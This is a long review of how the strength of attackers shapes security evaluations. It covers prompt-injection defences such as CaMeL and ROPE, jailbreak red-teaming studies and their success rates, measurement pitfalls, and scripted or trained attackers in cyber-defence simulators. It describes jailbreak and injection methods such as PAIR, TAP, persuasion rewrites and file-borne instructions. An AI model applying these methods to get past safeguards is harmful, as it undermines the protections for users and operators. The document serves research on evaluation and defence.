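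Newer defences have sometimes withstood a freshly trained attacker. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 28.9% of the time in a static test and 94.0% of the time when the attacker was trained by reinforcement learning. Against the paper's own defence, a separately trained attacker of the same type succeeded 9.0% of the time. *CoER* (2026) trained an attacker and defender together, then froze the defender and kept training the attacker, which never succeeded in more than seven of 1,187 cases. This is a better test than replaying old attacks, but the attacker resumed from a version that had trained alongside the defender and may have got stuck, as some of the Go attackers did.

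A trained attacker can also fail because it never receives a signal to tell better attempts from worse ones, so it can't start learning. *RAISED* (2026) reports this problem with an attacker it tried to train against its own defence. The paper does not count the failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claim to static attacks. The chess attacker that never won a first game had the same problem.

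### Defences that limit what an injection can do

AutoDojo had the least success against designs that restrict where the arguments of an agent's tools may come from. An argument is a detail the agent supplies when it uses a tool, such as the account number for a payment. In one such design, CaMeL, a planning model writes a program that fixes which tools the agent will use, and a second, quarantined model reads untrusted data but cannot alter that program (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). CaMeL also checks every tool call against rules about where each argument came from. ROPE, a simpler design, blocks a call if a sensitive argument comes from untrusted content rather than the user.

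Across five models, AutoDojo's success rate was at most 1.8% against CaMeL and 4.4% against ROPE. These figures alone are weak evidence, because the search made only six attempts per target, Ma and colleagues ran each test once, and ROPE comes from an overlapping group of researchers. The design of the defences is a better reason to believe the figures. If untrusted text cannot supply the recipient of a payment, the attacker's choice of words does not matter. Unlike a series of failed attacks, this argument applies to any text an attacker could write.

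Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because the agent in these designs makes its plan before reading any untrusted text, so the attack is certain to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. They suggest testing such designs on tasks where the right action depends partly on what the agent reads.

The argument still depends on the rules being right. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with its rules switched off, leaving only the separation between the two models. In one category of attack, injections succeeded in 138 of 141 trials with one model. Two attacks of another kind succeeded when the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The agent wrote a program that carried out whatever the file said, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but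 the agent completed far fewer tasks.

Ma and colleagues also measured how the defences affected ordinary tasks. The share that GPT-4o-mini completed fell from 66.7% to 26.3% with CaMeL, but only to 59.6% with ROPE. They left CaMeL out of their second benchmark because it needs rules written for each set of tools.

Rules based on where data came from cannot settle some requests. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from the file, and its origin doesn't show whether the bill is genuine or forged. CaMeL's threat model excludes such cases. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes four separate systems that still have the same few failures, and treats them as a limit of this whole approach. Anyone who claims that CaMeL stops injections therefore has to specify which requests the claim covers.

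The argument also applies only to a system that has the structure. *INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent, another system that restricts tool use, on agents that type commands into a computer. Neither detectably reduced attack success compared with no defence. The researchers limit this finding to their adaptations, which left out much of the original CaMeL.

Formal guarantees for jailbreak defences can fail in a similar way. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) examined six defences, three of which had mathematical guarantees. Two of those guarantees assume that the harmful part of a prompt is a short piece of text at the end, which the defence can disrupt or delete. A fluent request framed as fiction has no such part, so the theorems remain true but do not apply. The paper used jailbreaks that were already public and did not adapt them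 to any defence, so an attacker needs no great skill to get around such guarantees.

With structural defences, a conclusion depends less on the quality of the attacker in the test and more on the rules, the software that enforces them and the list of things the attacker cannot touch. Evaluators can check these by reading the code and the policies, but attackers are still useful for finding mistakes in them.

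### Whether unlimited attackers overstate the risk

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large amount of computing power and, in some tests, details of the defence. Ma and colleagues object that such tests show only whether someone can break a defence in principle. Few criminals have such resources, and an outsider who plants an injection in a stranger's inbox will not see the agent's reasoning. AutoDojo's more limited attacker beat PIGuard in 4.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two tests used different models, tasks and rules for success, but the gap is large enough to matter to anyone forecasting losses.

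Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know the design and have ample computing power. A defence may legitimately rely on an attack requiring a lot of computation, as encryption does, but only if the attack requires more than current technology can provide. Nasr and colleagues do not think a day of computation on a cluster of graphics processors meets that standard. They also accept that filters are useful in practice against unsophisticated attackers.

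Their data suggest that many of the attacks needed little computing power. In the scenarios where the search attacker succeeded against a defended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries to the first success was between 14 and 46, depending on the defence. For GPT-5 Mini it was between 38 and 110. This weakens the objection about computing power but not the one about access, because the search had access to the system's output after every query.

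Newer models resist more attacks, but the attacker's budget still affects the result. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

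## How red-teaming results change with the attacker

Most red-team reports describe a single attacker, so readers can't tell how much the result depends on that attacker. A few studies have run many attackers against the same systems, called targets in this section.

### Attackers of different capability

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model attacking the other. The attackers were 22 open models, and the 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Safety-trained models usually refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first removed the attackers' safety training. The attackers used up to four published methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench requests. They had up to 25 attempts at each request, and the attack counted as successful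 if any attempt worked. Each pair's score came from its most successful method.

The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. For most targets, the highest success rate any attacker achieved fell gradually as the target's score approached the best attacker's (0.62), then dropped sharply once the target scored higher.

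They also fitted a curve for each target. For an exam score x, let logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The capability gap d is the attacker's logit minus the target's, and the curve is

logit(success rate) = k × d + b.

Here k sets how quickly success rises with the gap, and b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with an exam score of 0.56, the published fit has k = 2.30 and b = 2.98. An attacker with a score of 0.30 has a gap of −0.85 − 0.24 = −1.09. The right-hand side is then 0.48, which corresponds to a success rate of 62%. The same calculation for other attackers gives:

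| Attacker | Exam score | Gap | Predicted share of requests broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.15 | −1.98 | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 | −1.63 | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.30 | −1.09 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.62 | +0.25 | 97% |

An evaluator who used only the smallest attacker would report that the target resists five in six harmful requests, but almost every request succeeds when the largest attacker is used.

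The success rate also depends on the target's safety training. Against an equally capable attacker, the fitted rate is 95% for Qwen2.5-32B, 39% for Llama-3.1-8B and 2% for Llama-2-7B, a model known for refusing even harmless requests. An evaluator can therefore predict little from the capability gap without the curve fitted to that target.

Those curves are uncertain. The fit explains 82% of the variation in success rates for Qwen2.5-32B, but only about 30% for OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Llama-2-7B, nearly half of the observed rates fell outside the curve's 95% intervals. In a comparison of fitting methods, the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty for missed points, averaged 0.46, so the intervals could be as wide as 46 percentage points on average.

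Panfilov and colleagues use a median curve to forecast that human red-teamers, whom they assign an exam score of 0.898, will succeed less often as models overtake them. When attacker and target are equally capable, that curve's b of −0.79 implies a success rate of 31%, but the median b in their published fits for the targets they included is about 1.2, which implies 77%. The predicted decline is therefore more credible than the predicted success rates. Exam scores may also be a poor measure of attacking skill. The researchers acknowledge that special training could make a weak model a much stronger attacker, and the Go program that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs is an extreme example.

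### Attackers that do well on exercises

Practice exercises are another common way to judge an attacker's skill. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compares exercises with real research code by testing whether language models can break defences that protect image classifiers from adversarial examples. Of the 75 defences, 51 were research implementations and 24 came from a self-study course that rewrites published defences to make them easy to analyse. The model had to write a program that slightly altered 1,000 images, and the attack succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its original level.

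Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the 51 research defences (a figure caption in the paper gives 9). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 exercises and 11 research defences. Both models did far better on the exercises. Their ranking differs between the two sets, but with samples this small, that could be partly chance.

Most failures on research code were programming failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form, computed gradients for 22, and successfully attacked 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. An old library doesn't make a classifier more robust, but these 16 defences would look perfect in a table of success rates. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would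 probably do much better. Evaluators still need to check whether a failed attacker actually tested the defence.

### Manual and automated attackers

Crucible, a public site run by the security company Dreadnode, sets challenges in which players try to make a language model reveal a secret or misuse a tool. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 players on 30 challenges. They counted each player's work on one challenge as a single case. Players solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases where they used any automation and 47.6% of cases where they worked only by hand.

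Because the players chose their own methods, this doesn't show that machines are better attackers. Someone who writes a script can program and probably intends to keep trying, and either trait could raise the success rate. Someone who sends three messages and gives up counts as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. Even if every attempt had the same independent 1% chance of working, a session of 8 attempts would succeed about 8% of the time and a session of 472 would succeed 99% of the time.

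The two groups also overlap. Of the 347 cases that used automation, 187 included manual sessions too, so a person may have found the idea and then used a script to try variations. Players succeeded in 63.1% of these mixed cases and 76.9% of the fully automated ones. The researchers had to infer who was using a script, partly from the number and timing of requests, and they say they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

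Success rates also depend on the type of challenge. About 85% of players used automation on popcorn, where a chatbot guards a database table, and one script succeeded on its 614th attempt. Half of the players who automated solved it and none of the manual players did, but only about four people tried it by hand. On extractor, the challenge with the most players, 33% of manual players succeeded, compared with 27% of those who automated. Mulla and colleagues point out that players who can solve a challenge by hand in minutes have no reason to write a script. Scripts are therefore more common on hard challenges, which should lower their success rate, but the people who write them are persistent, which should raise it, and we can't separate these effects with this data.

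Other evidence suggests that skilled people can outperform automated attackers. In the competition described earlier, human attackers broke scenarios that an automated search did not. Panfilov and colleagues list several methods that people discovered and automated attackers tend not to find on their own, such as spreading a harmful request over several turns. They add that people often miss the unnatural strings of text that gradient methods find.

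Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, ran several attackers against the same models. The Pliny attack in their comparison is a set of fixed prompts named after a well-known human jailbreaker. These are the shares of HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 4% |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 5% |
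| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 2% |
| Pliny | 63% | 37% | 14% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 28% |

Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the fixed human prompts did better than three automated attackers that refine their attacks. AutoRedTeamer, the researchers' own system, did better still, but it also relies on human ideas because it chooses and combines techniques from a library based on published research. The choice of attacker also changes which model looks safer. Llama resisted TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo better than GPT-4o did, but was weaker against the other three. However, the attackers used different numbers of model calls. Against Llama, TAP used 762 per request and AutoRedTeamer used 14, plus 82 in preparation.

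### Three Claude models and four kinds of attack

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, and added Fable 5.1 some months later. Two of the four attacks, TAP and PAIR, revise their prompts based on the target's replies. The third, PAP, uses a persuasion technique to rewrite each request once, without feedback. The fourth, h4rm3l, applies six fixed disguises, such as encoding the text. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, from different companies, rated the reply harmful.

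| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (only part of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| h4rm3l | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

A test using only the fixed disguises would have made Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 look almost unbreakable. But part of the gap between static and adaptive attacks arises because the study counts each of the six disguises per request as a separate attempt, while it counts a whole TAP search with many prompts as one. Against Opus 4.8, the disguises produced 80 successes, so they broke at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. Counted per request, TAP succeeded at least 8 times as often as the disguises, compared with 50 times in the table. For Fable 5, the per-request ratio is at least 23.

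The ranking of the models also depends on the attack. TAP succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (667 times) and Fable 5.1 (685 times), but under PAP, Fable 5.1 failed about two and a half times as often as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate under every attack, though its rank varied by subject. With TAP and PAP combined, it had the highest failure rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%, and never failed on requests to develop software exploits, where Opus 4.8 failed 21.9% of the time.

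Much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP comes from empty replies. Across the TAP and PAP tests, Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. An empty reply is still a successful defence if the goal is to measure how often a model produces harmful text. The rates that exclude empty replies are more useful for predicting what might happen if a later version blocked fewer requests.

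Comparisons with Fable 5.1 are less reliable because the attacker changed too. The first two models faced a version of Qwen3-32B, and Fable 5.1 faced the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success by a similar factor for every attack, but PAP's success rate was 18 times as high against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, while TAP's was less than twice as high. This argument is weak because PAP depends entirely on the attacker's first draft, so an attacker that writes better could improve PAP far more than a search like TAP, which can correct poor drafts. Franco treats the direction of the change as more reliable than its size. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show whether the attacker caused the change, but Franco has not done so.

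### When success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and must do so accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had. Differences in the number of attempts cause the same problem in red-teaming.

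A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B reported a success rate of 89% for an attack that varies the model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG, a gradient-based attack. But the first attack sampled 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while GCG used only one response. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts.

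Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a setting that makes the output very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 attempts each, the best method reached 88% on the same model and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that repeating a plain request can match some elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend using repeated plain requests as the baseline for any new method that gets many attempts.

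Judges can also distort a comparison. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

t × a + f × (1 − a).

Suppose attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two models. If the judge labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes on the first model, the measured success rate is 46%. If it labels 90% and 30% as successes on the second, the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors caused the difference.

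Changing the judge has reversed model rankings in actual evaluations. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. In Franco's study, Opus 4.8 looks the least robust of the three models if one or two of the five judges are enough to confirm a success, but Fable 5.1 looks the least robust if three or more are required.

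Success rates also depend on the choice of requests. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests includes a question about using adult dating apps. Of its ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A high success rate on such requests is little evidence of danger. Even with clearly harmful requests, the success rate depends on the set. When Panfilov and colleagues repeated their PAIR tests on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, every attacker succeeded more often than on HarmBench.

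These objections concern rates and rankings, not the proof of a weakness that a single checked success provides.

### Forecasting failures that a test was too small to find

A developer may test a few thousand requests before releasing a model that will receive billions. The zero-success calculation given earlier treats all failed attempts alike, but some come closer to succeeding than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test request, they measure the probability that the model produces a particular harmful output, even if it usually refuses. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest in a much larger set of requests.

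The method relies on −ln(−ln p) for the most dangerous request rising roughly linearly with ln n, where n is the number of requests and p is the probability that a request produces harmful output. In an invented example, the highest probability is 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 100 requests and 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) among 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in requests, the highest probability is about 1 in 180 among 10,000 requests and 1 in 50 among 100,000. A developer whose small test produced no harmful output could then expect some of the 100,000 requests to produce it within a few dozen tries.

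Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 later ones. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these tests tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

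The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after a refusal. The forecasts therefore apply only to the stand-in attacker that made the attempts, as does the zero-success limit.

The forecast can still help evaluators choose between attackers on a fixed budget. In one experiment, they could generate attacks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or buy 10 to 100 times as many from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options' highest probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. In some cases, Sonnet wrote more effective attacks, but Haiku was the better choice because it could make many more attempts.

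## Simulated network defence against scripted attackers

A learned network defender is a program that watches a computer network and responds to intrusions on its own, using a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no such defender in commercial use. Nobody can train one against live break-ins on a working network, so researchers train and compare these programs in simulators, where the attacker is usually a script. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, complain that researchers test learned defenders almost exclusively against attackers that never adapt.

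Many of these tests use CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, an open-source simulator in which one program attacks a network and another defends it. The CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions, are based on it. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the organisers write attackers for each scenario and entrants build a defender to stop them. In the second challenge, CAGE 2, entrants could train against the same scripted attackers they would later be scored against.

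### The network and the scripts in CAGE 2

CAGE 2 dates from 2022, and *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) still calls it a widely adopted benchmark. It simulates a company network of 13 machines, divided into users' computers, important servers, and a section with one critical operational server. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules. On each turn the attacker can scan for machines, break into one, gain fuller control of it or disrupt it. The defender can monitor the network, analyse a machine, remove malicious files, restore a machine to a clean state, set up a decoy service or do nothing. Simulated users cause false alarms. The defender sees the network as a row of bits, with fixed positions for each machine.

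The best possible score is 0. The defender loses points on every turn for the access the attacker holds, and loses more each time it restores a machine. Games last 30, 50 or 100 turns, and the final score is the sum of the average scores for each game length and attacker. A defender that does nothing scores −3,112, while the winning entry scored −54.57.

There are three scripted attackers. B-line starts with full knowledge of the network and takes the fastest route to the critical server, with little variation. Meander has to explore, and it tries to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next. The third attacker does nothing, so a defender facing it can lose points only by restoring machines needlessly.

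### Specialists for known attackers

The winner of the first CAGE challenge trained one policy against B-line and another against Meander, then trained a controller to choose between them. The winner of CAGE 2, a team from Cardiff University, also used two specialists and a way of choosing between them. This approach works well against two known scripts, but each specialist is close to a best response to one opponent. Such a response can do very badly against other opponents, as the poker program built to beat A60 had already shown.

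Wolk and colleagues entered six defenders in CAGE 2. Their best, Multi-Ensemble, in which 37 neural networks vote on each action, came second. They then tested all six against RandomMeander, an attacker that none of them had faced. It is a modified version of Meander, which attacks a machine again only if its last attempt failed and so doesn't return to machines it has lost. RandomMeander may attack any machine it has found. It wastes turns on machines it already controls, which makes it weaker by most measures. Over 100 turns, a defender that does nothing lost 794 points against RandomMeander, compared with 972 against Meander.

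Five of the six learned defenders did worse against RandomMeander than against Meander. Multi-Ensemble's loss rose from 19.5 to 26.8 points, and that of a single tuned network rose from 22.8 to 37.5. Both losses are still small compared with the 175 points lost by a simple rule that only restores machines. The increase is probably because RandomMeander tries to retake machines it has lost, which the defenders had never encountered in an attacker. The sixth defender improved, but it had been by far the worst of the six against Meander.

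Small changes to the network did more harm than the new attacker. In one test, Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two servers without changing the attackers' routes, and Multi-Ensemble's total loss tripled from 57 to 172 points. It had learned how to respond to each numbered position in its input, including which decoys to use, so after the swap it applied those responses to the wrong machines. When they instead gave the attacker extra routes, which they consider a more realistic mismatch between simulator and network, the loss rose only to 71.

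King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave their defender a graph of the network, with a node for each machine and links between machines that communicate. They tested one version against "sleepy" forms of B-line and Meander, which have a 50% chance of skipping each turn. This version lost about half as many points to the sleepy B-line as to the original, and about the same or slightly fewer to the sleepy Meander. The Cardiff defender's loss grew by up to 1,982% against the sleepy attackers, and its controller chose the specialist for B-line when the attacker was the sleepy Meander.

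However, the version that coped with sleepy attackers still depended on the order in which the graph listed the machines. When King and colleagues shuffled that order, its score fell to −1,951, close to the −1,999 of a defender that acts at random. Two other versions apply the same calculation to every machine, wherever it is listed, and their scores changed by less than 2%. They scored slightly worse than the first version on the original CAGE 2 test, so anyone choosing by that score alone would have picked the version that depends on the order of the machines.

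### A more damaging attacker with the same moves

RandomMeander and the sleepy attackers are less capable than the scripts they are based on. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit of CAGE Challenge 4 that included a change making the attacker more capable.

CAGE 4 simulates a military organisation with several separate networks. Five defending agents work as a team for 500 turns, and the number of computers changes from game to game. The team loses points when simulated users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts operations. The scripted attacker is a finite-state machine. It keeps a label for each computer it has found, such as "scanned" or "fully controlled". On each turn when it is free to act, it picks a computer and draws its next action at random, using the probabilities set for that computer's label.

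Rice and colleagues tested the two CAGE 4 defenders with published code and trained networks, which later researchers use as reference points. One is KEEP, the graph-based defender from King and colleagues, which finished fifth in the competition. The other, H-MARL Expert, appeared after the competition and splits the job into sub-tasks under a rule-based controller. The researchers wrote a new attacker by hand, called Wrecker, which has the same labels and actions as the standard one. They changed six of the eight main rows of probabilities. These are three of the changed rows, for machines in a part of the network that the attacker has not yet searched:

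| Label of the chosen machine | Next action | Standard attacker | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | Search for more machines | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Scanned | Check for decoys | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Scanned | Break in | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| User access | Search for more machines | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| User access | Gain full control | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Full control | Search for more machines | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Full control | Disrupt operations | 0.25 | 0.55 |
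| Full control | Degrade services | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Suppose each attacker has just scanned a machine, and every action it tries there succeeds. The chance that its next three choices for that machine are to break in, gain full control and do damage, in that order, is 12.5% for the standard attacker (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and 68% for Wrecker (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95).

When choosing targets, Wrecker also puts 64% of the weight on machines it already controls, while the standard attacker gives them no extra weight. Wrecker therefore keeps returning to places where it can do damage. With both changes, KEEP's average score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.43 to −842.76.

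Most of KEEP's extra loss came from the attacker's choice of targets. With the new probabilities but the old way of picking machines, KEEP scored −316.62. Raising the weight on controlled machines to 16% lowered the score to −539.17, and 32% lowered it to −773.08. The probabilities account for 129 of the 928 points between the standard attacker and Wrecker, and the choice of targets accounts for the other 799, at least when the probabilities change first. An evaluator could copy a real intruder's techniques exactly and still misjudge the damage badly by guessing wrong about which machines it would return to.

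Some of the damage from a more aggressive attacker may be unavoidable, so a larger loss doesn't by itself prove that a defender is brittle. Rice and colleagues also tried a simple rule that uses the true state of the network to restore any compromised machine. Their figures imply a score of about −275 for this rule against Wrecker. Most of the damage was avoidable with perfect information, but a real defender has less information and may not be able to match the rule.

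Testing more scripts might not have revealed the problem. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight other rule-based attackers from the Trident project. Seven did less damage than the standard one, and KEEP lost only 206 points to the eighth. Averaging those eight results would have given a loss of 129, which is better than the official score. H-MARL Expert still did better than KEEP against Wrecker, so the standard attacker ranked the two defenders correctly here but greatly understated how much either could lose.

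### Training an attacker against each defender

Masukawa and colleagues automated the search for a damaging attacker. In their system, Trident, one language model summarises the logs of earlier attacks, a second proposes a strategy, and a third turns the strategy into a program. The program attacks a defender whose policy stays fixed. Reinforcement learning updates only the second model, a small one with 7 billion parameters. The model is rewarded when attacks gain control of machines or disrupt them, and penalised when attempts fail. In CAGE 4, the generated program replaces the standard attacker's probabilities, target priorities and handling of new information. It can't read hidden facts, such as which services are decoys, so its successes are fair under the simulator's rules.

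The researchers trained a separate attacker for each of four CAGE 4 defenders, and for one in CyberWheel, another simulator. They compared it with the standard script, with a conventional reinforcement-learning attacker that chooses each action directly, and with the same small language model before training. Lower scores mean more damage, and CyberWheel uses a different scale:

| Defender | Standard script | Conventional trained attacker | Untrained language model | Trident |
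|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 |
| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 |
| MARL, a simpler team of agents | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 |
| CyberWheel defender | 4,575 | −66 | 2,108 | 36 |

Trident increased the four CAGE 4 defenders' losses by an average of 628% over the standard script. The conventional attacker increased them by only 36%, and against the second version of H-MARL it did a third as much damage as the untrained script. That result reflects the attacker's training more than the defence. But in CyberWheel the conventional attacker did slightly more damage than Trident, so neither method was stronger everywhere.

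Trident's results are not worst-case scores either. Its reward counts events in the log, such as machines taken over, and only partly overlaps with the points the defender loses. Against H-MARL Expert, it did about as much damage as Wrecker, which Rice and colleagues wrote by hand without any search. (The two teams used the same trained defender but different test software.)

### Treating the scores as a game

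Game-theoretic evaluation looks at a whole table of attackers and defenders instead of a single pairing. The evaluator assumes that the attacker will choose whatever does the most damage, and looks for the mixture of defenders that limits this damage. Two of Wolk and colleagues' defenders can serve as an example. One is Multi-Ensemble, which came second in CAGE 2, and the other is a single network, trained on one set-up after another, which came eighth. These are their scores over 100 turns:

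| Defender | B-line | Meander | RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | −11.5 | −19.5 | −26.8 |
| Single network | −19.8 | −18.2 | −24.7 |

If B-line and Meander are the only attackers, the best plan is to use Multi-Ensemble in about 17% of games and the single network in 83%. The expected loss is then 18.4 points against either attacker. The competition ranked Multi-Ensemble much higher because it added up the results, which rewards a large advantage against B-line. An attacker free to choose would seldom use B-line against these two defenders.

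Once RandomMeander is added, the attacker should always use it because it does the most damage to both defenders. The defender should then always use the single network and expect to lose 24.7. The differences are small, and Wolk and colleagues report that their results varied a lot between random seeds, but the example shows how one new attacker can change the solution. The double-oracle method deals with this by adding each newly trained best response to the table.

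According to Wolk and colleagues, Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler tried to train a network defender through self-play with pools of past opponents, but struggled to reach a stable policy against an attacker that kept changing. They then simplified the defender's problem to optimal stopping, which means deciding when to act. This made a game-theoretic solution possible, and the resulting defender was more robust to changing attackers.

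### Points that have nothing to do with the attacker

Even if the standard CAGE 4 attacker copied a real intruder perfectly, the score could still mislead. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts one point from the defending team for every order to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's instructions. KEEP gives about 77 such orders per game, and the penalty makes up 41.4% of its loss against the standard attacker, compared with 27.3% for H-MARL Expert. The penalty accounts for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between the two defenders. Some penalty is reasonable because restoring a machine interrupts work, but most of the gap does not reflect a difference in how well the two defenders stop intruders.

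The charge also applies to restoration orders that have no effect. A restoration takes five turns, and the simulator silently discards any order the agent receives during that time, but still charges for it if it is another restoration. Both reference defenders avoid this by checking whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check in H-MARL Expert, its score fell from −136.43 to −282.41. The agents carried out exactly the same actions as before in all 100 games, so more than half of the new loss was for orders that changed nothing on the network. KEEP fell to −286.90 without its check, which would leave the two defenders only 4.5 points apart.

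Chance also affects the scores, because KEEP draws each action at random from its policy and the official test fixes the random numbers for the network but not for the defender. KEEP's average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and Rice and colleagues saw two runs of the same KEEP policy differ by 14.9 points. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the difference between them has a standard error of about 9 points, so their scores don't establish which is better.

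The way a defender picks its actions matters much more than this noise. When KEEP always takes its most probable action instead of drawing one at random, its score drops from −187 to −552. Scores also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training program and ran it with three random seeds, and the resulting defenders scored between −317 and −190. Researchers who compare a new method with one published version of KEEP may therefore be comparing it with a lucky or unlucky training run.

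The share of KEEP's restorations counted as correct also depends on the test. It is 45.6% if an intruder must really have been on the machine, but 71.6% if an earlier alert about the machine is enough. Rice and colleagues found that none of the five published sets of comparisons they examined fully specified the defender's version, the sampling, the scoring rule and the attacker. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a higher score came from better defence.

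### Moving policies out of the simulator

Training on real or virtual machines would avoid some of the simulators' oddities, but it is slow. Wolk and colleagues cite a fully virtualised network in which one training game took 20 to 30 minutes. A million games would take about 40 to 60 years on a single copy of the network. Researchers therefore hope to train a policy in a simulator and then move it elsewhere.

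In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tested how well a trained stand-in for an attacker keeps its strength in a new simulator. They trained attack policies in CyberWheel and used them in other simulators without retraining. Since each simulator describes machines and actions differently, they wrote a translation layer that describes both by the stages of an attack. With this layer, a policy that won 99.1% of games in CyberWheel won 47.4% in NetSecGame. A cruder transfer, which matched inputs and outputs only by their position in a list, gave a win rate of 13.5%.

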